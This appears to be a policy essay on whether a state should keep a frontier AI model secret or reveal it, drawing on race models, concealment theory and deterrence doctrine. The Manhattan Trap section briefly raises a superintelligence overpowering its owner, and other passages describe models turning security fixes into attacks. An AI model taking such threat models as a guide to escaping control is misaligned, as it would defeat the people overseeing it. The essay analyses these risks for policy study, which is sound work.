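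Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind overall, and his best guess was six. The lag varies by task. A state that withheld Fable 5 for its web design would have had exclusive use for about five weeks, but withholding Mythos for its hacking would have given it far longer. Anthropic had finished training Mythos by late March. ChinaTalk reports that in June a co-founder of Z.ai predicted a Chinese equivalent before the end of the year. In December 80,000 Hours still expected one "within months". Mythos's lead over Chinese companies' public models has therefore lasted more than eight months.

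However, a rival may not need an equivalent model. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 each. A state that withheld Mythos would no longer have been the only one with this ability.

### If outsiders can never use the model

A state could limit its model to a few agencies. That would stop a rival from opening a false account or collecting the model's answers. It would also make the weights harder to steal. Nevo says there is no reliable way to ensure that nobody can extract the weights of an AI system connected to the internet, so a model on an isolated network is safer. But isolation doesn't rule out theft through a bribed employee or a tampered chip, and a rival could still train its own model.

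Withholding a model would also do little to slow that training if similar models stayed on sale. For example, a rival could use Fable's answers to train its own model to do much of what Mythos can do. Competitors also weaken exclusivity by selling their own models. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. To keep its advantage, a state would have to hold back every leading company's models, not only the one it used.

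Francis (2026), who runs an AI company that serves police forces, proposes a similar arrangement in which the public would get much weaker models, the government and its partners would keep the full versions, and public money would replace the lost sales. His argument assumes that distillation is the main reason Chinese models are so close behind. If the Institute for Progress is right, distillation has closed about half of the lead China would otherwise face, and the chip shortage would preserve the rest whether or not the government took the models off the market.

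ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would trail by 13 to 14 months if they couldn't follow American releases at all. That is a reasonable upper limit on the lead from a model that is never hosted, if nothing similar is on sale. If comparable models stay on sale, the lead is more likely to be six to nine months, and shorter for tasks such as web design. Theft could cut either lead to days, and the owner might keep planning as if it were still ahead.

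The gap could also grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that it may reach nine months as the United States tightens chip exports and American companies block distillation. ChinaTalk's estimate already includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the November rule on overseas data centres could reduce that supply.

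## Would a state gain more by hiding the capability or by showing it?

A state that had a frontier model to itself for six to nine months could use it quietly, or it could let its rivals know that it was ahead and hope that they became more cautious. The better choice depends on what the state wants the model for, because a rival can undo some advantages as soon as it learns of them.

### Four uses for an exclusive model

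Finding software flaws is the capability with the best public evidence. If a program's maker doesn't know about a flaw, there is no fix, and whoever finds it can attack the computers that run the program. A state with the strongest model could search common software for such flaws, fix some to protect its own systems and keep the rest for spying or sabotage. A lead of a few months can matter a great deal here, as the gap between Kimi K3 and the strongest American models in hacking tests showed.

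Intelligence agencies collect more messages, images and documents than their staff can read. A model can translate and sort this material and pick out the few items an analyst should see. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes and find more connections, but a rival with a model six months older could do much of the same work. For this use, the amount of secret material and the number of chips an agency has probably matter more than having the best model.

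Military staffs could use a model to draft plans, look for weaknesses in them and play through an enemy's likely responses far more often than officers could on their own. There is no public evidence of how much a frontier model improves on a good staff's plan, and only a war would fully test whether it does.

A model can also speed up AI research by writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. Unlike the other uses, this could prolong the exclusive period. A state that used its model to build the next one sooner might still be ahead when rivals matched the first.

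### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on research speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews.

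METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is less precise in its overall judgement and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

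METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff told METR that models mostly assisted researchers and didn't yet do the most important work alone. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

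The estimate has several weak points. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's analysis choices, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, as Bot Mutiny notes. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

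METR's figures allow a rough estimate of what exclusive use would add to a lead. If a laboratory works at s times its old pace, AI accounts for a share a of the increase, and the exclusive period lasts T months, the extra progress is

E = (s − 1) × a × T

With s = 1.9 and a = 0.8, an exclusive period of six to nine months would add the equivalent of 4.3 to 6.5 months of progress at the old pace. With s = 1.3 it would add about two months, and with s = 3 it would add 10 to 14. These figures overstate the gain because the rival's own models would also speed up its research.

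The gain also depends on having researchers and enough chips for experiments, so an intelligence agency with an exclusive model but no AI laboratory would get almost nothing from this use. For now companies have the advantage, and a government would need to own or direct a laboratory to share in it.

### Why some capabilities depend on secrecy

Military strategists faced the choice between hiding and showing a capability long before AI. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) studies "clandestine capabilities," which, unlike a new tank, lose much of their value once the adversary knows of them. For example, the United States has reportedly tried to disable North Korean missiles before launch with cyber and electronic attacks. If North Korea learned which weaknesses these attacks exploited, it could fix them.

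But a weapon that nobody knows about can't deter anyone. Green and Long's title refers to *Dr. Strangelove*, a film in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but doesn't tell the Americans in time. Mahnken (2020) points out in *Selective Disclosure* that the Soviet Union later built a real system for automatic retaliation, called Perimetr, and kept quiet about it for some time.

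A state could tell an adversary that it has a secret weapon, but the adversary may not believe it. Proof would be more convincing, but it might also show the adversary how to defend itself. Green and Long therefore think that whatever makes such a capability useful in war tends to make it less useful in politics.

### When states reveal their secrets

According to Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, earlier scholars focused on crises and wars, when secrecy is most valuable, and mostly concluded that states should hide their capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that a long peacetime rivalry is different because a state spends years competing for allies and trying to influence its rival's plans. A reputation for strength can then be worth more than the fighting power the state loses by revealing a capability, since war may never come.

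They argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability that it could duplicate, since losing it would then do little harm, or when it is unclear whether the adversary could develop countermeasures.

The article's main case is the American hunt for Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the United States could track them very well and hid this ability, because the Soviet Union could respond by building quieter submarines. A spy ring then gave the secret away, the Soviet Union responded, and the United States took years to recover part of what it had lost.

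Green and Long describe two cases from the 1980s that lie at opposite extremes. According to East German intelligence, CANOPY WING was an American programme to disrupt the Soviet military's command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The United States had every reason to hide it, because it was hard to replace and the Soviet Union could apparently have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. This exposed an American ability to listen to Soviet air defence units, but the United States had other sources. New codes and procedures would also have been expensive for the Soviet Union, and its air defence forces would probably have resisted the change.

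These cases fit the two conditions well, but they are a small sample, and the account of CANOPY WING comes from a foreign spy service. The historical record is also biased, because historians know least about the secrets that states kept best. A formal study of secret capabilities, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024), points out that the record is uneven because most states conceal or exaggerate their power.

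### The risk of copying

A rival can sometimes counter a capability without copying it. The Soviet Union could defeat submarine tracking by making its own boats quieter, without learning to track American ones. In other cases, showing a capability might lead the rival or another country to build it too.

David Allison and Stephen Herzog discussed the risk that others will copy a revealed capability, which specialists call technological diffusion, in an exchange with Green and Long (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020, *Correspondence*). Green and Long's theory would favour revealing a technology if the owner could easily replace it and the adversary had no countermeasure. But the adversary might build its own version within a year, and the owner would then have to defend against it.

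Mahnken, who heads a defence research institute in Washington, says armed forces hide breakthroughs they don't want others to copy, as well as weapons that an enemy could cheaply defeat.

Copying matters more when more rivals are able to do it. Few countries could have built a stealth bomber in the 1980s, even after seeing one. Several companies in two countries can train models close to the frontier, so copying is a much more immediate risk in AI.

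### The stealth aircraft

Mahnken argues that a state can gain by deliberately revealing some secrets. His main example is stealth, the shapes and materials that make an aircraft hard to detect by radar. The United States developed the F-117 attack aircraft and the B-2 bomber in secret and revealed both in 1988. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2021), a shorter essay, says that the Soviet Union had no easy answer to stealth and that the United States revealed the aircraft to make the Soviets spend money and time looking for one.

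The United States also revealed its stealth aircraft while hiding how they worked. It fed Soviet intelligence misleading technical details, according to Green and Long, who draw on the account of a CIA officer involved in the deception. In 1988 the CIA found no evidence of a Soviet system that could defeat stealth. The case is weaker evidence that the revelation made the Soviet Union waste resources, because the country collapsed three years after the two aircraft became public, leaving little time for the waste to build up.

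Mahnken suggests asking five things before revealing a capability: how much the rival cares about it, how hard it would be for the rival's bureaucracy to respond, how quickly the rival could counter it, how much that would cost, and how soon the owner could take its next step. The last question goes beyond Green and Long's conditions and suits AI well, because an owner with a better model nearly ready has less to fear from a reaction to the current one.

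Hiding a weapon can also make it less effective. Mahnken writes that in the 1860s the French army developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, in such secrecy that the army had little chance to learn how best to use it, and the gun made little difference in the 1870 war with Prussia. Holmes makes the same point about any weapon whose users can't practise with it in realistic conditions.

A secret AI model would have this problem too. Officers and analysts have to learn which of its answers to trust, and if only a few of them know that the model exists, the rest will plan without it. Green and Long report that some players in American war games have had to assume that secret programmes, which one organiser called "magic pixie dust", would work even though the players didn't know what they were.

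A rival that doesn't know about a hidden capability may also be overconfident. Mahnken warns that such a rival might even start a war it would have avoided had it known the real balance of strength.

### A stock of software flaws

Unknown software flaws are a clear case for hiding the details. A software company can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it, at little cost, and the fix protects everyone who installs it. A published fix also helps attackers find computers that haven't been updated. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, has already turned Firefox fixes into working attacks cheaply.

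A strong model changes the calculation a little, because it can keep finding new flaws. An agency that could find 50 more next month would lose less by revealing one than an agency whose experts had spent a year finding it. In Green and Long's terms, individual flaws become easier to replace, but the ability to find them remains hard to replace.

A secret stock of software flaws also loses value over time, because other people's models search the same software. Anthropic found in June that several weaker models could identify the same flaws that had alarmed Amazon's researchers. A state that saved its flaws for a war might find that a rival, or a volunteer with an ordinary model, had already reported them. It therefore has a reason to use them early, or to have them fixed while it can still get some credit. The US government already has a procedure for such choices, the Vulnerabilities Equities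 Process, in which agencies weigh a flaw's value for spying against the danger it poses to American computers.

A state can reveal its general ability to find flaws more easily than the flaws themselves. A rival that learned of the ability would have to update millions of machines faster, isolate its important networks or replace old software. By Mahnken's criteria, the ability is a good candidate for disclosure because these responses are slow and expensive.

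Anthropic's announcement of Mythos was something like a test of showing the capability, though by a company rather than a state. It reportedly alarmed Chinese officials, and calls for a Chinese equivalent followed. It doesn't seem to have brought the United States any concession.

### A research lead

A lead in AI research is harder for a rival to cancel, because nothing like a software fix would stop another country's laboratory from working faster. The rival can speed up its own research, steal from the leader or try to cut off the leader's chip supplies. Considering countermeasures alone, Green and Long's theory therefore favours showing the lead.

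Outsiders may not notice a capability unless the state shows it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it hadn't released. The company's estimate of its own acceleration was 1.7 before METR's report, and METR's estimate rose to 1.9 because it included newer internal models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He adds that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. If specialists could miss the acceleration, a rival state might too, although an intelligence service would have sources that the specialists lack.

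The risk of imitation is also greater with research than with software flaws. A rival that learned how AI had doubled a laboratory's pace could reorganise its own laboratories to do the same. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave this as one reason for the redactions. He wrote that sharing exactly what was driving the speed-up was commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

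Anthropic published the size of its research lead while hiding the cause, much as the United States did with stealth, though it gave different reasons and was not trying to deter a foreign government. A state could do the same by letting a trusted outsider confirm its lead without letting anyone publish how it got there. Knowing the size of the lead might still change how fast rivals worked and what risks they took.

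An owner can also disclose too little by accident. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration already under way. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A rival that relied on the public report would have underestimated Anthropic's lead.

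### Showing the ability without the weights

A model's owner can reveal its abilities in several ways while keeping the weights secret, and each way gives rivals something different.

| What the owner does | What rivals learn | What rivals still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Announces a test score | That the owner claims the ability | Proof, the method and the model |
| Publishes a result anyone can check | That the ability is real | The method and the model |
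| Invites an outside evaluator | The evaluator's judgement | The method and the model |
| Has flaws fixed that the model found | Those flaws, and evidence of the ability | The flaws it has kept |
| Sells hosted access | The ability in detail, and answers to train on | The weights |
| Publishes the weights | The model itself | Usually the training data |

A state can come closest to convincing others of a hidden capability by publishing results they can check. When OpenAI's unreleased model solved olympiad problems in July 2025, mathematicians could read the proofs and confirm that they were correct, and the proofs contained nothing that would let a rival rebuild the model. A state could similarly prove an ability to find software flaws. It would publish a digital fingerprint of its report on a flaw, a short string that anyone with the report can compute but nobody can turn back into the report.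 After the software's maker had fixed the flaw, the state would release the report, and anyone could confirm that it matched the earlier fingerprint.

Showing a capability works less well for military planning and intelligence. A state can't show that its plans are better without revealing them, and if it proved that it had understood a rival's messages, the rival would probably change its codes. Mahnken also suggests hinting at abilities that don't exist, which could confuse a rival but would make it harder for the state to convince anyone of its real ones.

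Rivals still learn from any convincing demonstration that the result is possible. That alone can save them months, because a laboratory choosing among ten research directions would rather use its chips on one it knows can work. In September 2024 OpenAI showed o1, its first reasoning model, but hid the model's reasoning and described its training only in outline. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which performed about as well on several mathematics and programming tests. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, so the demonstration may not have been DeepSeek's only help. Even so, R1 came only four months after o1, whose weights nobody outside OpenAI had received.

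A state can lose less by waiting to demonstrate the capability until its exclusive period is nearly over. If rivals will have a substitute in two months anyway, a demonstration gives away much less than it would at the start of that period, and the state can still gain some influence from it. Mahnken describes armed forces doing something similar when they show off a weapon whose usefulness is fading. But the owner of an AI model can't be sure when a rival will catch up, and if it waits too long, the rival may demonstrate the same ability first.

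## Does secrecy speed up an arms race or slow it down?

Secrecy can speed up an arms race or slow it down. A state that hides its best model leaves its rivals to guess how far ahead it is, and if they guess too high, they may rush to close a gap that doesn't exist. But rivals who can see exactly where everyone stands may also rush, because in a close race each can hope to win by skipping precautions. Several scholars have built formal models to work out which effect is larger.

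In models of technology races, a hurried laboratory gives up safety by testing its new system less, and a resulting accident could harm every country, including the careful ones. In models of war, a frightened rival can also attack.

### A race in which caution costs speed

The best-known race model is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a skill level x, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions), and its score is

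score = x − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI first. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A careless team can rarely overtake a much more skilled one when μ is 10, but it nearly always can when μ is 0.1.

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

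Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what it knows and what it expects the others to choose. One example has two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2.

Suppose first that neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added a risk ε of disaster, which lowers its chance of winning safely by ε/2. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to cut safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

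If each team knows only its own skill, its best safety level is half its skill (s = x/2), so the weakest teams take the largest risks. The more skilled team still wins. Its skill averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3, which leaves a one-in-three risk of disaster.

Finally, if both teams know both skills, the weaker team will drop every precaution when that gives it a chance of winning, because at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. The stronger team then can't set its safety level higher than its lead without being overtaken, so a lead of 0.3 limits it to s = 0.3. The lead is below 1 in three out of four cases, and the average risk of disaster is 5/12, or 42%.

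The formulas in the paper give the following risks for this case and two others.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 67% |

In the first case, the more the teams know, the more likely a disaster is. A team that knows only its own skill takes big risks when it is weak, so the winner takes big risks only if both teams are weak. When everything is public, the winner takes big risks whenever the teams are close in skill, even if both are strong. The gap in disaster risk grows as skill matters more. At μ = 4, the risk of disaster is 8% if teams know only their own skill and 23% if they know everyone's.

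The last column shows the opposite effect. When enmity is lower and skill matters little, letting the teams see each other lowers the risk from 78% to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues mention this exception, but readers often remember only the headline result. Complete ignorance is safest in all three cases, but a state that already runs a frontier model can test it, so it can choose only whether its rivals know too.

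The percentages are useful only for showing which way the risk moves, because nobody has measured μ or e for a real race.

### When luck also counts

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score wins with certainty. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption, because research involves luck and a weaker team sometimes gets there first. They keep the rest of the model, with two states, and let the first state win with probability

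P = exp(m·a) / (exp(m·a) + exp(m·b))

where a and b are the two states' scores. The number m, which they call decisiveness, shows how reliably a better score brings victory. Suppose two equally skilled states race, and one drops all its precautions while the other keeps all of its own. The reckless state wins 73% of the time if m is 1, and 99.8% of the time if m is 6. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss and cutting safety gains nothing. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the earlier one.

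Higher decisiveness nearly always makes the race more dangerous, and it also determines whether secrecy is safer than openness. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' example, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, secrecy is safer only when decisiveness (m) is above 6. The exact threshold is specific to that example, but an m of 6 means that recklessness almost guarantees victory over an equal, so secrecy has the advantage only in a fairly extreme kind of race.

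Luck improves safety more in an open race than in a secret one because states in an open race know when they are level. If a slightly better score is certain to win, two level states each have every reason to cut safety a little further. When luck also affects the outcome, that extra cut improves the odds only slightly, and both states quickly become more careful. States that can't see each other's skill don't know whether the race is close, so a change in the odds affects their choices less.

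The two papers therefore disagree about how often openness is dangerous, mainly because they make different assumptions about luck. High enmity matters in both. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser tests its own version and can cause a disaster too. That makes every setting more dangerous, since each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This kind of race is closer to AI, where the companies that come second still run powerful models.

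Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. It then spent heavily on the project and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is best early on, when success is uncertain, and that secrecy may be safer near the end.

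Both models treat the race as a single contest that someone wins, but withholding a frontier AI model gives its owner a lead of months, until a rival has a substitute. Neither model lets states spy, attack or choose whether to reveal their skill, all of which matter for AI.

### The missile gap

A well-known case of a state overestimating a hidden rival comes from the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", meaning intercontinental missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet leaders hoped the Americans would think they were too far behind to compete and would make concessions on foreign policy.

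The Americans thought they were behind the Soviet Union in missiles, and they sped up. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States tested its first intercontinental missile in 1958 and began a rapid build-up. In 1961 it learned that the "missile gap" was in its favor, with 40 American missiles to four Soviet ones.

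This is good evidence that rivals who can't see each other's weapons may assume the worst. It is weaker evidence that knowing the truth would have stopped the race, because the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after it learned the real figures. Bad intelligence can explain why the build-up started so quickly, but not why it continued. President Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and a large programme is hard to stop once factories and air bases depend on it.

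The same rivalry also gives an example of the opposite mechanism. In the month of Khrushchev's boast, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and anyone with a radio receiver could confirm it. President Eisenhower had treated the American satellite programme as a low priority, but he now hurried it because the Americans could see that they were narrowly behind. The first attempt failed in December, and a satellite reached orbit in January 1958.

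Emery-Xu and colleagues cite South Africa as a case where secrecy may have slowed an arms race. It built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990, and no rival started a programme in response. The example is limited, since few of its neighbours could have built a bomb even if they had known.

### Why states hide what they build

Khrushchev could have calmed the Americans by showing them how few missiles he had, but that would also have shown them how weak he was. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) generalises the problem. In its models, two states spend on arms and then bargain over a dispute. If the bargaining fails they fight, and their arms determine how each fares. Neither state begins with any secrets, yet each keeps the other unsure of its exact strength, even though the uncertainty can lead to war.

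Suppose, to simplify, that a rival could predict exactly how much a state would arm but couldn't check. The rival would offer just enough in negotiations to satisfy a state of that strength. The state could then save money by secretly arming less and still get the same offer. Expecting this, the rival would offer less, and the state would then do better by secretly arming and rejecting the offer. The only stable outcome is one in which neither side can predict exactly what the other will do. Some offers will then be too low, and the state that receives one may go to war.

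Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd that had a similar result. In it, states that others think are weak tend to arm in private because they can then get better terms. This may apply to a country that is behind in AI and quietly building a stronger model.

Besides bargaining, states may have military reasons to hide their strength. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that leaders have often found convincing ways to show their strength without much sacrifice. When they still hide it, he argues, they often do so because an enemy that knows what it faces can prepare for it. He also argues that a state may go to war because it overestimates a rival, as well as because it underestimates one. Underestimation is the usual worry, but a state that overestimates a rival may attack because it believes that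 waiting will only make things worse.

### Attacking a programme that may not exist

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, examine wars that start because a state is about to become much stronger and its neighbours would rather fight now than face it later. Economic growth is the classic cause of such a shift in power, but Debs and Monteiro observe that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments, such as a nuclear programme. A state chooses whether to make these investments, so its rivals can deter it from making them.

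If rivals can see the investment perfectly, there is no war, because the state knows that starting the programme would bring an attack and so doesn't start. If rivals can't see it, the state may be tempted to finish the programme before they find out. The rivals know this, so they may attack without firm evidence that a programme exists. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003, over weapons programmes that investigators later failed to find, is an example.

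The strength of suspicion that justifies an attack depends on the stakes. In the simplest case, where a strike is certain to work, a government that cares only about its own losses attacks if

p × L > W

where p is the probability that the secret programme exists, L is the loss if it succeeds, and W is the cost of striking. If the loss would be ten times the cost of a strike, a suspicion of just over 10% is enough. If it would be a hundred times the cost, 1% is enough. A state that believes its survival is at risk could thus talk itself into attacking on very thin evidence.

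Secrecy looks much worse here than in the race models because Debs and Monteiro's states can stop the race by force. Armstrong's teams can only go faster or slower, so their ignorance does harm only through its effect on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2016 model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, in which a rival's estimate of how soon a weapons programme will finish predicts preventive war better than the programme's existence does. If the same holds for AI, rumours that a rival's project is almost complete would be more dangerous than knowing that the project exists.

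### The Manhattan Trap

These older arguments became more urgent once some people expected AI to change the balance of power outright. In 2024 the US-China Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches human abilities. The case for a race usually extends beyond human-level AI to superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind that case and argues that, if they hold, a race would be self-defeating.

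The case for racing depends on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage. To do so, it would have to be able to defeat a rival's nuclear forces and arrive suddenly, because other states could keep up with gradual improvements in military power. The second is that governments recognize that advantage and act rationally to protect their own survival.

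Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions. First, if superintelligence could neutralise a country's nuclear deterrent, China or Russia would have a reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. They might choose a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike, hoping the United States wouldn't answer with nuclear weapons. Second, a system that could overpower a superpower's armed forces could also overpower its owner, and a race gives developers less time to learn how to control it. Third, whoever controlled the system would have enormous power at home. A hurried, secret project would give the public no say, and Katzke and Futerman think it would probably undermine the democracy it was supposed to defend.

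Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions in which a race wouldn't bring a serious risk of war. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, the project might stay secret, or rivals might think they could win. Katzke and Futerman dismiss the first because it contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed, and the third applies only to a close race that the United States could lose. They think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required. That may be right for the data centre, but the evidence on satellite monitoring suggests that a state could hide a training run inside a known site. Secrecy is therefore more realistic than they allow, although Debs and Monteiro's argument shows why it might not prevent a war either, since rivals who expect a secret project can attack without finding one.

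Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state would most like everyone to hold back and races only if it expects the others to race. The table uses illustrative numbers, which are not theirs, to show how secrecy matters. Each number is the value of an outcome to one state.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 4 | 0 |
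| The state races | 3 | 2 |

If a state's payoff is 4 when both it and its rival hold back, 3 when only it races, 2 when both race and 0 when only the rival races, its best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. If it thinks the probability that its rival is holding back is q, its expected payoff is 4q from restraint and 3q + 2(1 − q) from racing, so restraint is better only if q is above two-thirds. A government that can't see its rival's work may never be that sure, and then both sides race although both would prefer that neither did. Inspections or other disclosures could raise q.

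Supporters of a race would dispute the numbers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, have both argued that democracies should use AI to gain military superiority. If a government thinks it can control the system and deter an attack, it may value winning alone at 5 instead of 3. It would then do better by racing whatever its rival did, and more information about the rival wouldn't help. This is a prisoner's dilemma. So Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends heavily on how dangerous a government thinks winning would be.

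Others doubt that anyone would gain a decisive advantage. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) writes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He concludes that it makes no sense to give up safeguards permanently for a lead that vanishes within months. Later results are more mixed. In 2026, Kimi K3 nearly closed the gap in some tasks but remained far behind in hacking. But even a lead of six to nine months is hardly decisive if the rival can tolerate being behind for that long.

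This objection weakens the case for racing more than it weakens "The Manhattan Trap", because Katzke and Futerman assume a decisive advantage only to test that assumption. If the assumption is false, a state has much less to gain from a race, and its rivals have much less reason to start a war over one.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Katzke and Futerman treat an attack on an AI project as a danger, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to use the threat of one to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project,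 starting with covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run and going as far as bombing data centres. The threat is meant to deter every state from trying.

Hendrycks and colleagues think something like this already exists, because AI projects are easy to damage. To keep it stable, they propose that states agree on steps of escalation, build data centres away from cities, and make them transparent to one another. Transparency is essential because a state might otherwise mistake an ordinary chatbot service for a superintelligence project and attack it.

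Withholding a model, especially without disclosing it, works against this arrangement. The main criticism on this point appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns of two mistakes. The United States might see China buying chips for a national cloud service, conclude that it was close to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new way of designing models and fail to act in time.

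The article gives several reasons to expect such mistakes. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but a breakthrough in algorithms may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 even though the chip trade was closely watched. The work is also spread over many laboratories, and progress might come in a burst that is over before intelligence agencies understand it. Spying creates another problem, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal from it too. A state that caught a spy couldn't tell whether he had come to measure or to steal.

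Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility would be a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that without an agreed way of escalating, frightened states would strike early anyway. They also expect the dangerous phase to last longer than critics fear. They most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors with no human involvement, and they say most projections have this process taking months or years to reach superintelligence.

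The first part of Hendrycks and Khoja's answer is fair, but it shows only that racing in secret would be dangerous with or without a doctrine of sabotage. If rivals can't see what a state is doing, the threat of sabotage is still dangerous, because they might attack on suspicion, as Debs and Monteiro describe.

Another objection is that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Secrecy strengthens this objection, because a state that might avoid detection does better by trying than by stopping. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow the work and show rivals how determined the state was.

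But companies and governments also have other reasons to protect a model. The strongest security against spies, with isolated networks and a few vetted staff, also hides the work from a rival that only wants reassurance. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want states to protect the weights of the most advanced models from terrorists. A rival could interpret the same security as protection against theft or as preparation for a bid for dominance, depending on how much it already feared the owner.

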